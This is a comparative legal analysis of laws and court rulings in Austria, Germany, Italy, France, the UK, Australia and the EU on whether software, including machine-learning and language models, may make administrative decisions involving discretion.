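The government deliberately left a bar on discretion out of Section 18a. The notes to the March draft state that discretion or a margin of assessment does not rule out full automation from the outset. They cite legal writers who think that software can exercise discretion if the administration has set out in advance, by regulation or internal instruction, how it will use that discretion. For decisions with a simple structure, officials could also work out the typical cases beforehand and program an answer to each. Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, a tabloid report that cites the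 technology site heise, says that the law as passed covers cases with discretion.

A program with written rules fits this reasoning well, because an official who approves the rules has in effect decided every case that falls under them. According to the notes, machine learning fits less easily, because people often cannot foresee or trace how such a system reaches a result, and factors outside the law may influence the result unnoticed. The notes therefore say that the authority should be able to trace the training data, and they generally rule out systems that keep changing by themselves. After a change in the law, the authority would have to approve and test the system again.

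But the bill requires only "sufficient" technical understanding because, according to the notes, the government did not want to exclude machine learning altogether. An authority meets this requirement if it can make a well-founded forecast of the results. This is a much weaker requirement than approving rules. A director who can forecast that a program will waive about a third of debts knows what it will cost, and perhaps which groups it will favour, but she has still not decided what counts as hardship.

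### What the critics wanted changed

Nearly everybody who objected accepted some automation. The disagreement was about whether the limits should be in the Act.

The digital rights group epicenter.works argued in the consultation that the draft addressed the known faults of language models, such as invented facts, only through general requirements. It returned to the point in an open letter of 2 September 2026, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen*. A few weeks earlier, the state's AI assistant "ida" had wrongly described the vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and had made up a minister. The group supported full automation of clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but opposed full automation with language models without final human control.

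The letter also objected that the bill moved a central choice from parliament to the administration by letting it decide through regulations which matters to automate. This objection is more lasting, because better models would resolve the complaint about invented facts without changing who had decided to use them on asylum seekers or people with disabilities.

The letter's other example supports it less directly. In the Netherlands, discriminatory risk profiling led to false accusations of fraud against about 26,000 families. The profiles mainly selected families for scrutiny, and officials then made the decisions. A rule about fully automated decisions, on either the German or the Austrian model, would probably not have prevented this.

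Austria's bar association, ÖRAK, wanted a human being to have final responsibility, since the draft attributed automated decisions only to "the authority". Klagsverband (2026), which supports people in discrimination cases, asked the government to add checks for discrimination to the provision on monitoring and to set how often they must take place. The June bill requires continuing checks that the decisions are lawful, but it does not specifically require checks for discrimination or set how often checks must take place.

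The government did change the draft in other ways, and one change went against the critics. The March version let people opt out of automation at the start of a case and have a person decide, but the June bill dropped this right. In *Regierungsabgeordnete winken KI-Bescheide durch* (2026), a press release, the opposition Greens complained that a citizen would have two weeks to spot an error while the authority would have two months to withdraw the same decision. The comparison is fair, although the citizen's objection is the stronger tool because it cancels the decision automatically.

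According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a report from parliament, the state secretary responsible, Alexander Pröll, said in committee that only mass decisions would qualify, such as those on large numbers of similar grant applications, and not individual building permits. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence. Section 18a contains neither limit and requires only that a matter be "suitable". A later minister could name other matters by regulation, and a court would have to decide what "suitable" means.

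The bill also covers some administrative penalties, including those an authority imposes in a shortened procedure. In the dock labour case, Denning LJ thought that a body could rarely delegate the power to punish. In Austria the special right of objection does not apply to these penalties, though the ordinary objections remain available.

The lower chamber passed the bill on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026), and the upper chamber approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). It takes effect at the end of the day on which the Federal Law Gazette publishes it. Even then, no office can use section 18a until somebody has named a matter, tested a system and announced its use.

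A week after the vote in the lower chamber, the same coalition parties backed a committee resolution asking the government to report on writing laws in machine-readable form. According to News.at's *Law as Code*, the resolution's reasoning reserves decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment for humans. Members of the three parties evidently still find the German limit attractive as a principle, even though they had just passed a procedural Act without it.

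### Crediting the computer's decision to somebody

Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 solved a narrower problem. Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's, but a computer is not an official. The section therefore allows "any decision" that falls to the Secretary of State under the social security legislation to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Its wording covers debt waivers as well as weekly payments.

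Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 goes further by letting the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions or exercise powers under migration law. The Act then treats the minister as having made the decision personally. If the program was not working correctly, a neighbouring section lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant.

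An Australian tax case shows why a legislature might want such a clause. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to release him from a large interest charge. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. In 1987, the Austrian Constitutional Court had regarded this mental process as unnecessary. Where courts require it, an automated decision without a deeming clause may not bind anyone, including the office that sent it.

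These clauses settle whose decision it is, so the claimant knows whom to challenge, but they do not show that anybody exercised the discretion. Suppose a British official lets a program refuse every waiver request from claimants under 30. Section 2 makes the refusals formally valid, but the rule against fettering her discretion still applies. A court could quash them for the same reason that the housing minister's refusal was quashed in *Lavender*.

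The table applies the statutes to two of the jobs in the benefits office, assuming for comparison that each law covered it.

| Law | Weekly payment by software alone | Debt waiver by software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a legal provision permits it | No |
| Germany, Social Code | Yes, unless the case gives reason for an official to step in | Not expressly barred |
| Finland, section 53e | Yes, under rules written by people | Only after a caseworker has assessed the points that need judgement |
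| Austria, section 18a | Yes, if a regulation names it | Yes, if a regulation names it and the authority keeps a determining influence |
| UK, Social Security Act, section 2 | Yes | Yes, subject to the rule against fettering |

### How well the bar works

An advantage of the German prohibition is that an official can usually apply it by checking the statute for "may" and for a few recognised kinds of assessment. Three objections make it less simple in practice.

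Most statutes contain some vague term, and even a tax return raises questions about which expenses were necessary. If every vague term blocked automation, very little would remain for software, and the German tax office could not work as it does. A narrower rule, blocking automation only where courts leave the application of a term to the authority, would allow a program to assess somebody's character. The Fiscal Code avoids the problem by sending unusual cases to officials, but that depends on somebody recognising what is unusual, and a taxpayer who does not know that the free-text field matters will leave it empty.

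Internal guidelines can also remove discretion entirely. German authorities have to treat like cases alike, so a guideline that they follow consistently comes to bind them. If the director instructs her staff to waive every debt below €50 and collect the rest, they only have to compare each debt with that threshold. German lawyers have not settled whether such a decision still involves discretion in the sense of section 35a. If it does, the law requires a person to make a simple calculation. If it does not, an authority can remove the bar on automation by issuing itself an instruction, even though the legislature meant the bar to restrain the authority. The Fiscal Code already accepts something similar, because it lets software attach conditions to a tax assessment where the finance ministry has ordered this in general terms.

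The Austrian notes treat the guideline itself as the exercise of discretion. I think that is the more honest account of the choice itself, but it leaves the exceptional case open. British Oxygen could expect the ministry to listen before it applied its rule. An Austrian claimant gets that hearing only after the program has decided, and only if she objects within two weeks. That is fair for a fee notice, but it works badly for somebody who does not open her letters because she is ill, and people in that position are rather likely to be asking for a hardship waiver.

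The objection with the largest practical effect is that the bar covers only full automation. A German office that may not let a program refuse waivers can have the program propose the refusal and an official approve it with a click, and Section 35a then no longer applies. EU data protection law closes part of this gap, as the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores showed. An Austrian claimant may even be better off, because her decision is labelled as automated and, if she objects, a person has to decide again. A German claimant whose refusal was approved with a click gets a letter that looks like any other, and has to prove that nobody read the file.

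### Covilla's case for some discretionary decisions

Juan Carlos Covilla argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (2024) that authorities should be able to use AI in some discretionary decisions. The argument is attractive because discretionary decisions vary so much. Section 35a treats the choice of whether to waive €30 the same way as the choice of where to build a prison. The officials with whom AI would be compared are also inconsistent. Two caseworkers may judge the same hardship differently, and one caseworker may judge it differently late in the day.

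The usual argument against automating discretion is that discretion exists so that someone can respond to situations nobody foresaw. A program trained on past cases will handle those situations worst. Its mistakes also affect more people. A caseworker who defines hardship too strictly affects the few hundred people on her list, while a program using the same definition affects every applicant, and there are no colleagues whose different decisions would reveal the problem.

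Defenders of Germany's ban on automating discretionary decisions can also argue that a director who can state how she wants to use her discretion can write it down and have an ordinary program apply it, as the Austrian notes suggest. They can add that if she cannot state it, whoever trained the AI system is choosing what it does in her place.

I don't think the dilemma is as strict as it looks. A director could test several systems on the same old files, see who would get a waiver from each, debate the cases where they differ with her staff, and adopt one. That would be a real choice even if she couldn't write it as a rule, much like appointing a caseworker. But she would have chosen a pattern of results, whereas the claimant asked for a decision about himself, and the legislature probably intended him to get one when it gave her the waiver power.

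That leaves room for a narrower version of Covilla's position, in which software may grant waivers alone but must send an official every case it would refuse. Nobody is then refused a waiver unless a person has considered the case. The office, and ultimately the public, pays for mistaken grants, so somebody with authority over the budget has to decide how many are acceptable. The official also needs enough time to disagree with the program, or the office will again be paying somebody to approve whatever the program recommends.

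## Italy's teacher-assignment algorithm: discretion exercised in advance

The Austrian government holds that an official who approves a program's rules has exercised her discretion in advance. Italian judges had already reached much the same view in 2019, in two disputes over software that assigned teachers to schools. Those cases were harder because the education ministry never explained how the software produced its results.

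### Posts hundreds of kilometres away

In 2015 a school reform, Law 107, authorised the ministry to hire a large number of teachers on permanent contracts, in phases. Phase B filled vacancies left over from ordinary hiring, and phase C filled extra posts, partly for short-term cover. Each teacher applied once for both phases and ranked all of Italy's provinces by preference. Software then matched teachers to posts. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, algoritmo segreto per spostare insegnanti precari*, a digest of a newspaper report, 71,000 teachers applied. About 9,000 received an offer in early September, and 7,000 of those would have to move, mostly from the south to the north.

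The Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court, described the case of one group of teachers in judgment no. 2270 (2019). They were on the ranking list for Bari and wanted to work in upper secondary schools. In phase B the software gave them lower secondary posts in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, teachers ranked below them got permanent jobs in their own subject and home province.

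Some of this could have happened even if the code had no errors. Parliament had created the phases, and because phase B ran first, the better-ranked teachers had to choose from the posts left over from ordinary hiring. The posts near home came up after they already had an offer. But the judges treated the two phases as a single procedure, since each teacher had made one application and every contract had the same official starting date. The statute also required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in the order she had listed them, and the results did not seem to fit that requirement.

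In 2016 a second program ran a national transfer round and drew similar complaints. Teachers said it had sent them far away although their preferred provinces had free posts. The ministry refused to hand over the source code (the instructions its programmers had written) until the regional administrative court for Lazio ordered it to in 2017. *Diritto di accesso all'algoritmo, TAR Lazio apre nuovi scenari* records the claimants' argument in that case that the code's private origin did not matter because the ministry was using it for a public task.

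A teachers' union, Gilda, then paid for a report by engineers, and Molise Tabloid, a local news site, printed the union's account of it. The engineers found that the program used two languages, one of them the decades-old COBOL, and did a simple job in a needlessly complicated way. Lines of code were missing, as was the description of the database the program read from. The engineers could not tell whether the ministry or the software company had run the program on the teachers' data, and they concluded that nobody could fully check how it had moved teachers. Gilda had an interest in that conclusion, though the complaint about missing material is easier to verify than the one about the program's style.

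### A rule that people write and a machine applies

In 2018, the Lazio court ruled in favor of one group of transferred teachers. It objected that the ministry had left the whole assignment round to an unknown algorithm without doing any administrative work of its own. In the court's view, computers could only be used as a tool within an administrative procedure.

In April 2019 the Council of State overturned a different Lazio judgment, which had gone against the teachers hired in 2015. Its ruling was much friendlier to automation. The judges thought authorities should be encouraged to let software reach the final decision directly when they have many similar applications, verifiable data and no discretion, because this is quicker and rules out carelessness or dishonesty by officials.

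The judges then held that the technical rule inside an algorithm is still a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. It must therefore be public, reasonable and proportionate like any other rule. It must also leave the software no discretion and provide a reasonable answer for every possible case, "even the most improbable". Since administrative discretion cannot be handed to software, the authority itself must exercise it when the tool is designed, by weighing the competing interests, and must then keep testing and updating the tool.

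The teachers won because nobody could tell how the program had allocated the posts, which the judges considered a sufficient defect in itself. By then the ministry had already moved the teachers to suitable local posts, which it found after the Council of State ordered it in 2017 to look again, "beyond computer automatisms".

Seven weeks later, TAR Lazio maintained its position in judgment no. 6606 (2019). It held that a decision without reasons prevents the person affected, and then the judge, from following the authority's logic, and so undermines the constitutional right to defend oneself in court. Both courts wanted to help a teacher who cannot find out why she lost, but the Lazio judges required a person to think about her case during the procedure, whereas the Council of State accepted that officials could do their thinking once, in advance, for everyone.

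The second answer requires a lot of foresight. If the director of the benefits office wants to decide debt waivers this way, she must decide in advance how to treat a claimant whose disabled brother moved in last week. *British Oxygen* did not require such foresight of a ministry with a rule, as long as the ministry was willing to listen.

### Two lines of code

An invented example shows why the design stage matters. Three teachers compete for three posts, one each in Bari, Lecce and Milan. The ministry tells its programmer to "assign the posts according to score and preference".

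The program could take the teachers in order of score and give each the post she ranked highest among those left. Anna has the highest score and gets Bari. Bruno also wanted Bari, so he gets Lecce, his second choice. Carla gets Milan.

The other way is to consider everyone's first-choice province before anyone's second choice, using the score only to decide between teachers who want the same province. Anna and Bruno both put Bari first, and Anna gets it because her score is higher. Carla gets Lecce because she is the only one who put it first. When the program reaches Bruno's second choice, Lecce, it is already taken, so he is assigned to Milan.

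| Teacher | Score | Preferences in order | Post if score comes first | Post if province comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | Bari, Lecce, Milan | Bari | Bari |
| Bruno | 80 | Bari, Lecce, Milan | Lecce | Milan |
| Carla | 70 | Lecce, Bari, Milan | Milan | Lecce |

The programs differ only in the order of two lines. One line means "for each teacher, from the highest score down" and the other means "for each choice, from first to last". Whichever comes first takes priority. Both programs use the scores and the preferences, and both fill every post, so either programmer could truthfully say she had followed the instruction.

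Yet the two programs express different policies. Putting score first rewards merit and ensures that no teacher sees someone with a lower score get a post she would have preferred to her own. Putting province first gives two people their first choice instead of one, which a ministry worried about teachers refusing posts might well prefer. But it also penalizes teachers for ranking provinces honestly. Lecce would have gone to Bruno instead of Carla if he had ranked it first. A teacher therefore needs to know the order of the two lines before she fills in the form, because learning it in court three years later does little to help her.

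Nobody has established that this choice caused the trouble in Italy. But the digest of the 2015 newspaper report, whose journalist said she had obtained the "secret" algorithm, puts preference before score in its opening and score before preference further down. The provision the judges quoted does not settle the order by itself either. It governs how to go through one teacher's list, but not whether the program should finish with her before starting on the next teacher.

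A programmer who settles such a point is making policy, probably without noticing, and the ministry may not notice either. The ministry reportedly ran simulations before the 2015 round. A simulation can show that the posts fill up and the program does not crash, but it reveals a policy choice only to someone who already suspects one and runs the alternative for comparison.

This gives a fairly practical test of whether a program only executes its instructions. Suppose two competent programmers work from the same written instructions without consulting each other. If their programs can treat the same person differently, the instructions left a choice open, and whoever wrote the code made it. Under the delegatus maxim, that would transfer the ministry's discretion to someone parliament never chose, possibly a contractor's employee. In a case like this one, an official who knows about the two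 lines can fix the problem in a minute by deciding their order.

### What the software has to allow

The ministry had meanwhile appealed against the Lazio court's 2018 judgment on the transfer round, arguing that the algorithm only put the ministry's own directives into mathematical form. The High Authority had come to defend its scrap levy in much the same way in 1957.

In judgment no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) found that the ministry had merely assumed that the program complied with the law. The ministry had to prove this, at least by explaining the instructions it had given and how the program worked. The teachers kept their victory, but the judges replaced the Lazio court's reasons for objecting to the algorithm. They did not think that every detail of a 1990 procedure law could apply to algorithms, and they found the lower court's allusions to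 Orwell too emotional.

The December judges also went further than those in April. Germany's section 35a bars full automation where there is discretion, but the Council of State saw no reason, in principle or in practice, to confine algorithms to decisions without it. The judges doubted that the distinction holds up, because any exercise of public authority involves at least checking that the choice serves the law's purposes. The April judges had barred software from having discretion of its own. That is compatible with using software where the authority has discretion, if the authority makes its choices when it designs the program.

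Drawing mainly on EU data protection law, the judges then set three requirements.

People must be able to know the rule. This requirement covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The authority also has to translate the "technical formula" into the legal rule behind it, in terms that the people affected and a judge can understand, so releasing the code is not enough. For the invented program, one sentence on whose turn comes first would help Bruno more than the COBOL code. Suppliers cannot plead commercial secrecy, because a firm that provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that this requires. A system that keeps changing its own criteria has more difficulty meeting the requirement, as there may be no stable rule to translate.

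The judges required a human contribution capable of "controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision, a principle they called non-exclusivity. The software therefore has to show an official what it did in a given case and let her change the result. This is difficult in an allocation, because moving Bruno to Lecce means moving Carla out. The official needs to see the whole run, preferably before the teachers start arranging their moves. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the April judges' praise for software that goes straight to the final decision. The great advantage of requiring human review is that somebody can listen to the claimant with the brother, which a rule fixed in advance doesn't allow.

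The algorithm must not discriminate, even if everyone understands it and an official supervises it. The judges wanted authorities to correct the input data to prevent discriminatory results, with help from whoever trains the system. If teachers' scores counted only unbroken years of service, for example, the rule would be clear, but it would push teachers who had been seriously ill towards Milan. An official looking at one assignment at a time would see nothing wrong, so the ministry would have to compare results across groups to detect the problem.

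The judges presented these as general guarantees, but they decided the dispute about the algorithm on the ground that its method was opaque. How much explanation or supervision would be enough is therefore less certain. The ministry also lost on a point unrelated to software. Its rules required special-needs support teachers to stay in that type of post for five years, and by allowing no exemption it had unfairly shut them out of the transfer round.

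### When somebody made the choice openly

A better-ranked teacher may end up further from home because of a negotiated rule rather than bad code. Serra (2024), in *Sui trasferimenti dei docenti della scuola pubblica*, describes a ruling of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, about a teacher in the 2016 round who had put Sicily first and was assigned to Tuscany. The collective agreement for the round gave precedence to teachers who had passed a 2012 competition. A Palermo court thought that this defeated the ranking by merit, but the Court of Cassation upheld the rule in January 2024. It held that collective bargaining has to reconcile the conflicting interests of different groups of teachers, and that judges can review such choices only if they break the law, treat people unequally without justification or are manifestly unreasonable.

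An outcome that looks just like Bruno's can therefore be lawful if people with the authority to choose it did so in a text he could read. The judges review that choice lightly because they can see that it is a choice and who made it.

The Corte di Cassazione (2026) was less lenient in a judgment of 5 June on supply teachers. Since 2022 the ministry has assigned their yearly posts through a fully automated procedure, in several rounds, as vacancies appear. Teachers list the schools they would accept. Suppose the only vacancy in the first round is at a school Bruno did not list, so it goes to Carla, who ranks below him. In the second round, a school he did list has a vacancy. The ministry's procedure resumed below the last teacher given a post, so the second post would go to Dario, who ranks below Carla, instead of Bruno.

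The question was whether each round starts again at the top of the list or continues from where the last one stopped. The ministry chose to continue, which it defended as a way to save time, and Italian courts had split over this. The Court of Cassation found that the ministerial order treated teachers as giving up only the schools they had left out, and that the ministry's reading was unreasonable and contrary to the merit principle. It also rejected the argument about saving time, because a computer can easily find the best-placed teacher who wants a particular school. The ministry had published its order, but the disputed sentences were unclear enough for a processing rule to fill the gap. The ministry had used the same mechanism again in later years.

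### Law 132/2025

By then Italy had a statute on AI, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, whose Article 14 covers public administration (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Its core, according to the Sondrio bar association's summary, *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is that AI's role is always to support decision-making and officials remain responsible for the decisions. Authorities must also ensure that people can learn how the system works and trace its use.

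On paper the statute is closer to the Lazio court's idea of the computer as an instrument than to the April ruling, in which software could make the final decision directly. Scholars writing in 2026 do not agree that it changes much. della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, reads the Italian and German legislation as merely legitimising, meant to settle that automated decisions can be valid. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, finds in the case law itself a duty to have a human official adopt the final measure. If that is right, the statute only confirms what the judges had already required. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, thinks the statute reinforces the judges' approach to transparency.

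Iorio's reading fits the December ruling better than the April one. Della Cananea's is hard to reconcile with a law under which AI only supports the decision, unless a very light sign-off counts as deciding. The law probably does narrow the case law, but only for some programs, because it uses the EU's definition of AI, a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, points out that automated decisions need not involve AI in this sense. A program that works through a ranking in fixed steps probably isn't AI under this definition, so the 2019 rulings still govern it, while a model that has learned to score hardship is allowed only to assist.

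The statute does not adopt the German limit, so AI may assist with discretionary decisions too. Ferrari Zumbini would replace the old division between decisions with and without discretion with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions. That classification is easier to apply, but it would put the payment table and the investigation queue in the same class if software ran both, although only the queue involves choosing whom to pursue. Her concern about who controls the design stage is more useful. If officials exercise discretion by designing a program, a meeting about software specifications may be the only time anyone discusses the policy, and the people affected are unlikely to hear about the meeting.

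Primerano is more optimistic, arguing that an authority that writes its choices into an algorithm also binds itself to them, which makes its power easier to predict and control. This holds for the invented teacher program once the ministry has published the order of the two lines. It is less true of a learned hardship model, where an official may sign the proposal without anyone having settled what counts as hardship. The April judges would have asked the director for her rule, but an official who read only the new statute's clause on responsibility might think that signing was enough.

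## Self-learning systems: the French ruling of 2018 and the Belgian passenger-data ruling of 2022

In April 2019 the Italian judges could demand to see the education ministry's rule because someone had written one, even if the ministry never explained it. Software that learns from past cases may contain no written rule. The French Constitutional Council ruled on such software in 2018 and the EU's Court of Justice did so in 2022, and both required people to set the criteria beforehand.

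### Written rules and learned weights

*An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann, 2021) describes two ways of building a program. In a symbolic system, people write the rules, usually as "if this, then that". In machine learning, developers give a computer examples of inputs and outcomes, such as visa applications and the decisions on them, and the computer calculates the parameters that link the two.

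Under a written rule, the office might waive a debt if the claimant has less than €100 a week left after rent and heating. To build a learned model, a developer would feed a program ten thousand old requests along with the officials' answers. The program predicts an answer to each request, compares it with the real one and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error, over and over. The trained model might add 3 points for each child and 2 for each month of rent arrears, subtract 4 for an earlier waiver, and propose a waiver at 8 points or more. A claimant with three children, two months of arrears and an earlier waiver would score 9 + 4 − 4 = 9, so the model would propose a waiver.

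Nobody decided that an earlier waiver should subtract 4 points. The figure may reflect a sensible reluctance to forgive the same person repeatedly, or one strict caseworker who handled the repeat requests. The director could still read this small model and, by approving the points, turn them into a written rule. She can't do that with a modern neural network, which may have billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything as recognisable as rent arrears.

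A frozen model keeps the weights it had when training ended, but other models go on learning from new cases after the office starts using them. If next month's files push the deduction for an earlier waiver from 4 to 6, the same family scores 7 and has to repay, although neither the law nor the family's circumstances have changed. Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), compares a model that has passed its tests to a snapshot, which goes out of date as new information comes in. Gerards writes that many models keep updating themselves for this reason, and that this makes it easy to lose track of how they work.

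A model that keeps learning doesn't have criteria fixed in advance. A model that has stopped learning has fixed weights, but it may still contain no criterion that anyone chose or could state.

### What the French Council allowed

In 2018 the French parliament adapted the country's data protection law to new EU rules. One article widened the exceptions under which an authority could base a decision about a person on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the law took effect. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), they argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the administration would not know which rules lay behind its decisions and would have given up its rule-making power to software, and nobody could publish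 the rules beforehand.

The Council upheld the article. It reasoned that the law let an authority assess a person's situation by algorithm only according to rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance. The algorithm could not apply any rules except those of existing law, so the administration had not given up any of its powers.

The Council also relied on three conditions. First, the decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must describe its main features to the person on request. If secrecy prevents that, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. Second, the person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. Third, a fully automated decision may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. This last condition would matter for the debt waiver, because people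 who explain why they can't repay often mention an illness or a disabled relative, and a program that reads such a letter is processing health data. French law would then require a person to take part, however the program works.

The authority must also keep control of the processing and of how it develops, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the processing to them. The Council concluded from this duty that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision. The bar applies however accurate the system is. A system may still learn from new cases if the authority checks and approves each revision.

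The conditions the Council listed do not stop software from exercising judgement. A proposal in the Sénat, the upper chamber, would have done so by confining automated decisions to the strict application of legal rules to facts that somebody had established and legally classified on another basis. That is nearly pure execution and close to the Finnish rule, but the Council did not make it a condition. The French ruling mostly restricts the kind of software an office may use, whereas German law restricts the kind of decision it may automate.

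### Screening air passengers

The EU directive on passenger name records requires airlines to send booking data, such as itineraries, payment details and baggage, to a police unit in each member state. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. A Belgian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 21 June 2022 (C-817/19).

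The screening software compares every passenger with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also apply "pre-determined criteria". Gerards quotes the Commission's example of a passenger who flies a route that drug traffickers commonly use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. An official then reviews each match and passes on only those that need further examination. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that the software had been wrong about at least five of every six people it picked out.

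The benefits office's investigation queue works the same way, with lower stakes. Software selects people, and an official decides what to do about them. Germany's section 35a does not regulate such selection, but the EU judges regulated it closely because automated screening of everyone who flies seriously interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection. The criteria must include circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against, and must not disadvantage people of a particular religion or ethnic origin, even if the wording is neutral. The police units must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches, and people must make any changes.

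In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning software that can change how it assesses passengers, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". It added in paragraph 195 that such technology might make the official's review pointless. Because the technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked somebody out, and that person could then lose the right to an effective remedy, including the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

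The French bar applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis of a decision, so an office can avoid it by having an official sign off. In passenger screening, an official already reviewed every match, but the Court still excluded self-learning systems. It evidently thought that an official who cannot see why the program flagged a passenger has too little to review.

### How much paragraph 194 excludes

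Some lawyers read the paragraph as effectively banning machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads it as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. That would go further than the wording requires. If analysts use software to find a pattern in old cases, and the police then examine it and adopt it as a criterion, a person has determined that criterion in advance. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), call the exact scope debatable but have no doubt that the Court wants meaningful human intervention.

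Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, read the ruling more narrowly. They think the Court excluded only technology that nobody can review because nobody can tell what information it used, how it processed that information and by what criteria. They also consider the remark arguably *obiter* (the outcome did not depend on it) and take it to concern final decisions made by AI.

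The words "without human intervention or review" support them, but their other two points are weaker. The software in this case never made the final decision, since an official reviewed every match. The judges upheld the directive only by reading strict limits into it, so it is hard to treat one of those limits as a passing remark.

Gerards instead objects that the Court seems to prefer criteria drawn from police experience. Officers have stereotypes too, and she doubts that their profiles would produce fewer false matches or be easier to understand. She may well be right about the errors, but a court can read a prejudiced written criterion and strike it out, and the same prejudice is much harder to find when it is spread over a million model weights.

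### Cyber delegation

Herwig Hofmann, a law professor in Luxembourg, uses the term *cyber delegation* for giving decision-making powers to an automated system. In a chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), he asks whether the limits on delegating to people and agencies could also apply to software.

Hofmann starts from *Meroni* and its later softening. The legislature may give an agency limited discretion, as it did with ESMA, and he suggests that software could have the same kind of discretion. The legislation must then settle the essential elements of the decision, much as Article 290 requires when the legislature delegates powers to the Commission, and may not leave an AI tool to balance basic values, explicitly or implicitly.

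Hofmann finds a second limit in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any restriction of a right to be "provided for by law". He treats this as a built-in rule against delegation, because people must be able to find and read the law, and they cannot do this with computer code. For example, the EU uses satellite pictures to check farm subsidies, and Hofmann expects the regulation itself to set out how the authorities balance farmers' rights, instead of leaving this to the software that analyses the pictures.

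Hofmann is also concerned that anyone who delegates a task tends to know less about it than the delegate does, which makes control difficult. In the 1950s the High Authority could not explain its agencies' figures, but it could have demanded their books. A program may use more data than an official could read and rely on correlations she would never notice. If it keeps learning, its logic also changes while she is supervising it.

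Sometimes the authority doesn't even have the training data. The agency eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large border databases, hires private contractors to build its system for matching biometric data such as fingerprints and faces. According to research that Hofmann cites, the agency will not have access to the training data and so cannot check them for bias. It must, however, monitor the system's performance at least monthly. Hofmann would extend this monitoring to compliance with rights and legal principles. That makes sense, because a system can have a high rate of correct matches even if most of its errors fall on one group.

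Code is also harder for courts to review than ESMA's orders, which people can challenge directly. Code is not an act of an EU body, so a person can only challenge the individual decision and has to work back from it to the code.

A program cannot hold a legal power, so "cyber delegation" is only an analogy, but it is a useful way to borrow the legal limits on delegation. A more serious difficulty is telling basic value choices from other choices. Galetta and Hofmann themselves think it almost impossible to define discretion clearly, and would rather ask how far a system helps the administration do its job better. That approach is hard to reconcile with reserving some choices for the legislature.

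### A language model with frozen weights

Neither court had to consider a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can read a letter and write an assessment of it. Suppose the director gives one the Act, a page of guidance on hardship and a claimant's letter, and the model writes half a page of reasons ending with "collect". The model's weights have not changed since the day before, but nobody wrote those reasons or approved the way they balance heating bills against rent arrears.

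A lawyer defending this arrangement would argue that the model does not revise itself, so every claimant is assessed with the same weights. The office can test that version on old files, approve it and run a disputed case through it again. The director defined the criteria in advance when she wrote the guidance. Nobody writes a caseworker's reasoning in advance either, since she only has to give reasons afterwards, and the model provides those. On the narrow reading of paragraph 194, the question is whether people can review the system, and here they can at least test and overrule it.

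The opposing lawyer would reply that freezing the model's weights does not fix its criteria. The model may treat a cold flat as decisive in one letter and barely mention it in the next because the claimants phrased things differently. Paragraph 194 covers the weight each criterion carries, and in effect that weight varies from case to case without anybody setting it. The defender can answer that the payment table also gives different results for different incomes, and nobody calls that a revision. But the director can say before a case arrives how the table will treat it, which she can't do for the model.

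The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. It came from an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower chamber. According to its explanatory note, the amendment would stop the administration from making automatic decisions with algorithms that it no longer controls and cannot explain, such as deep learning. Language models are deep learning systems, and the note contains no exception for frozen ones. The note is not law, but it is good evidence of the duty's purpose. Paragraph 195 likewise rests on opacity, which freezing the weights does not reduce. Even Galetta and Hofmann, with their narrow reading, think the Court might be just as critical of language models. They point out that a language model's source code gives no insight into how it reached a particular decision.

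The model's written reasons are less helpful than they seem, because they may leave out whatever decided the result. Officials' reasons can have the same fault. An office can partly test for it by deleting the mention of the disabled brother from the letter and checking whether the decision switches between "collect" and "waive". This can show that a fact affected the decision, but not why.

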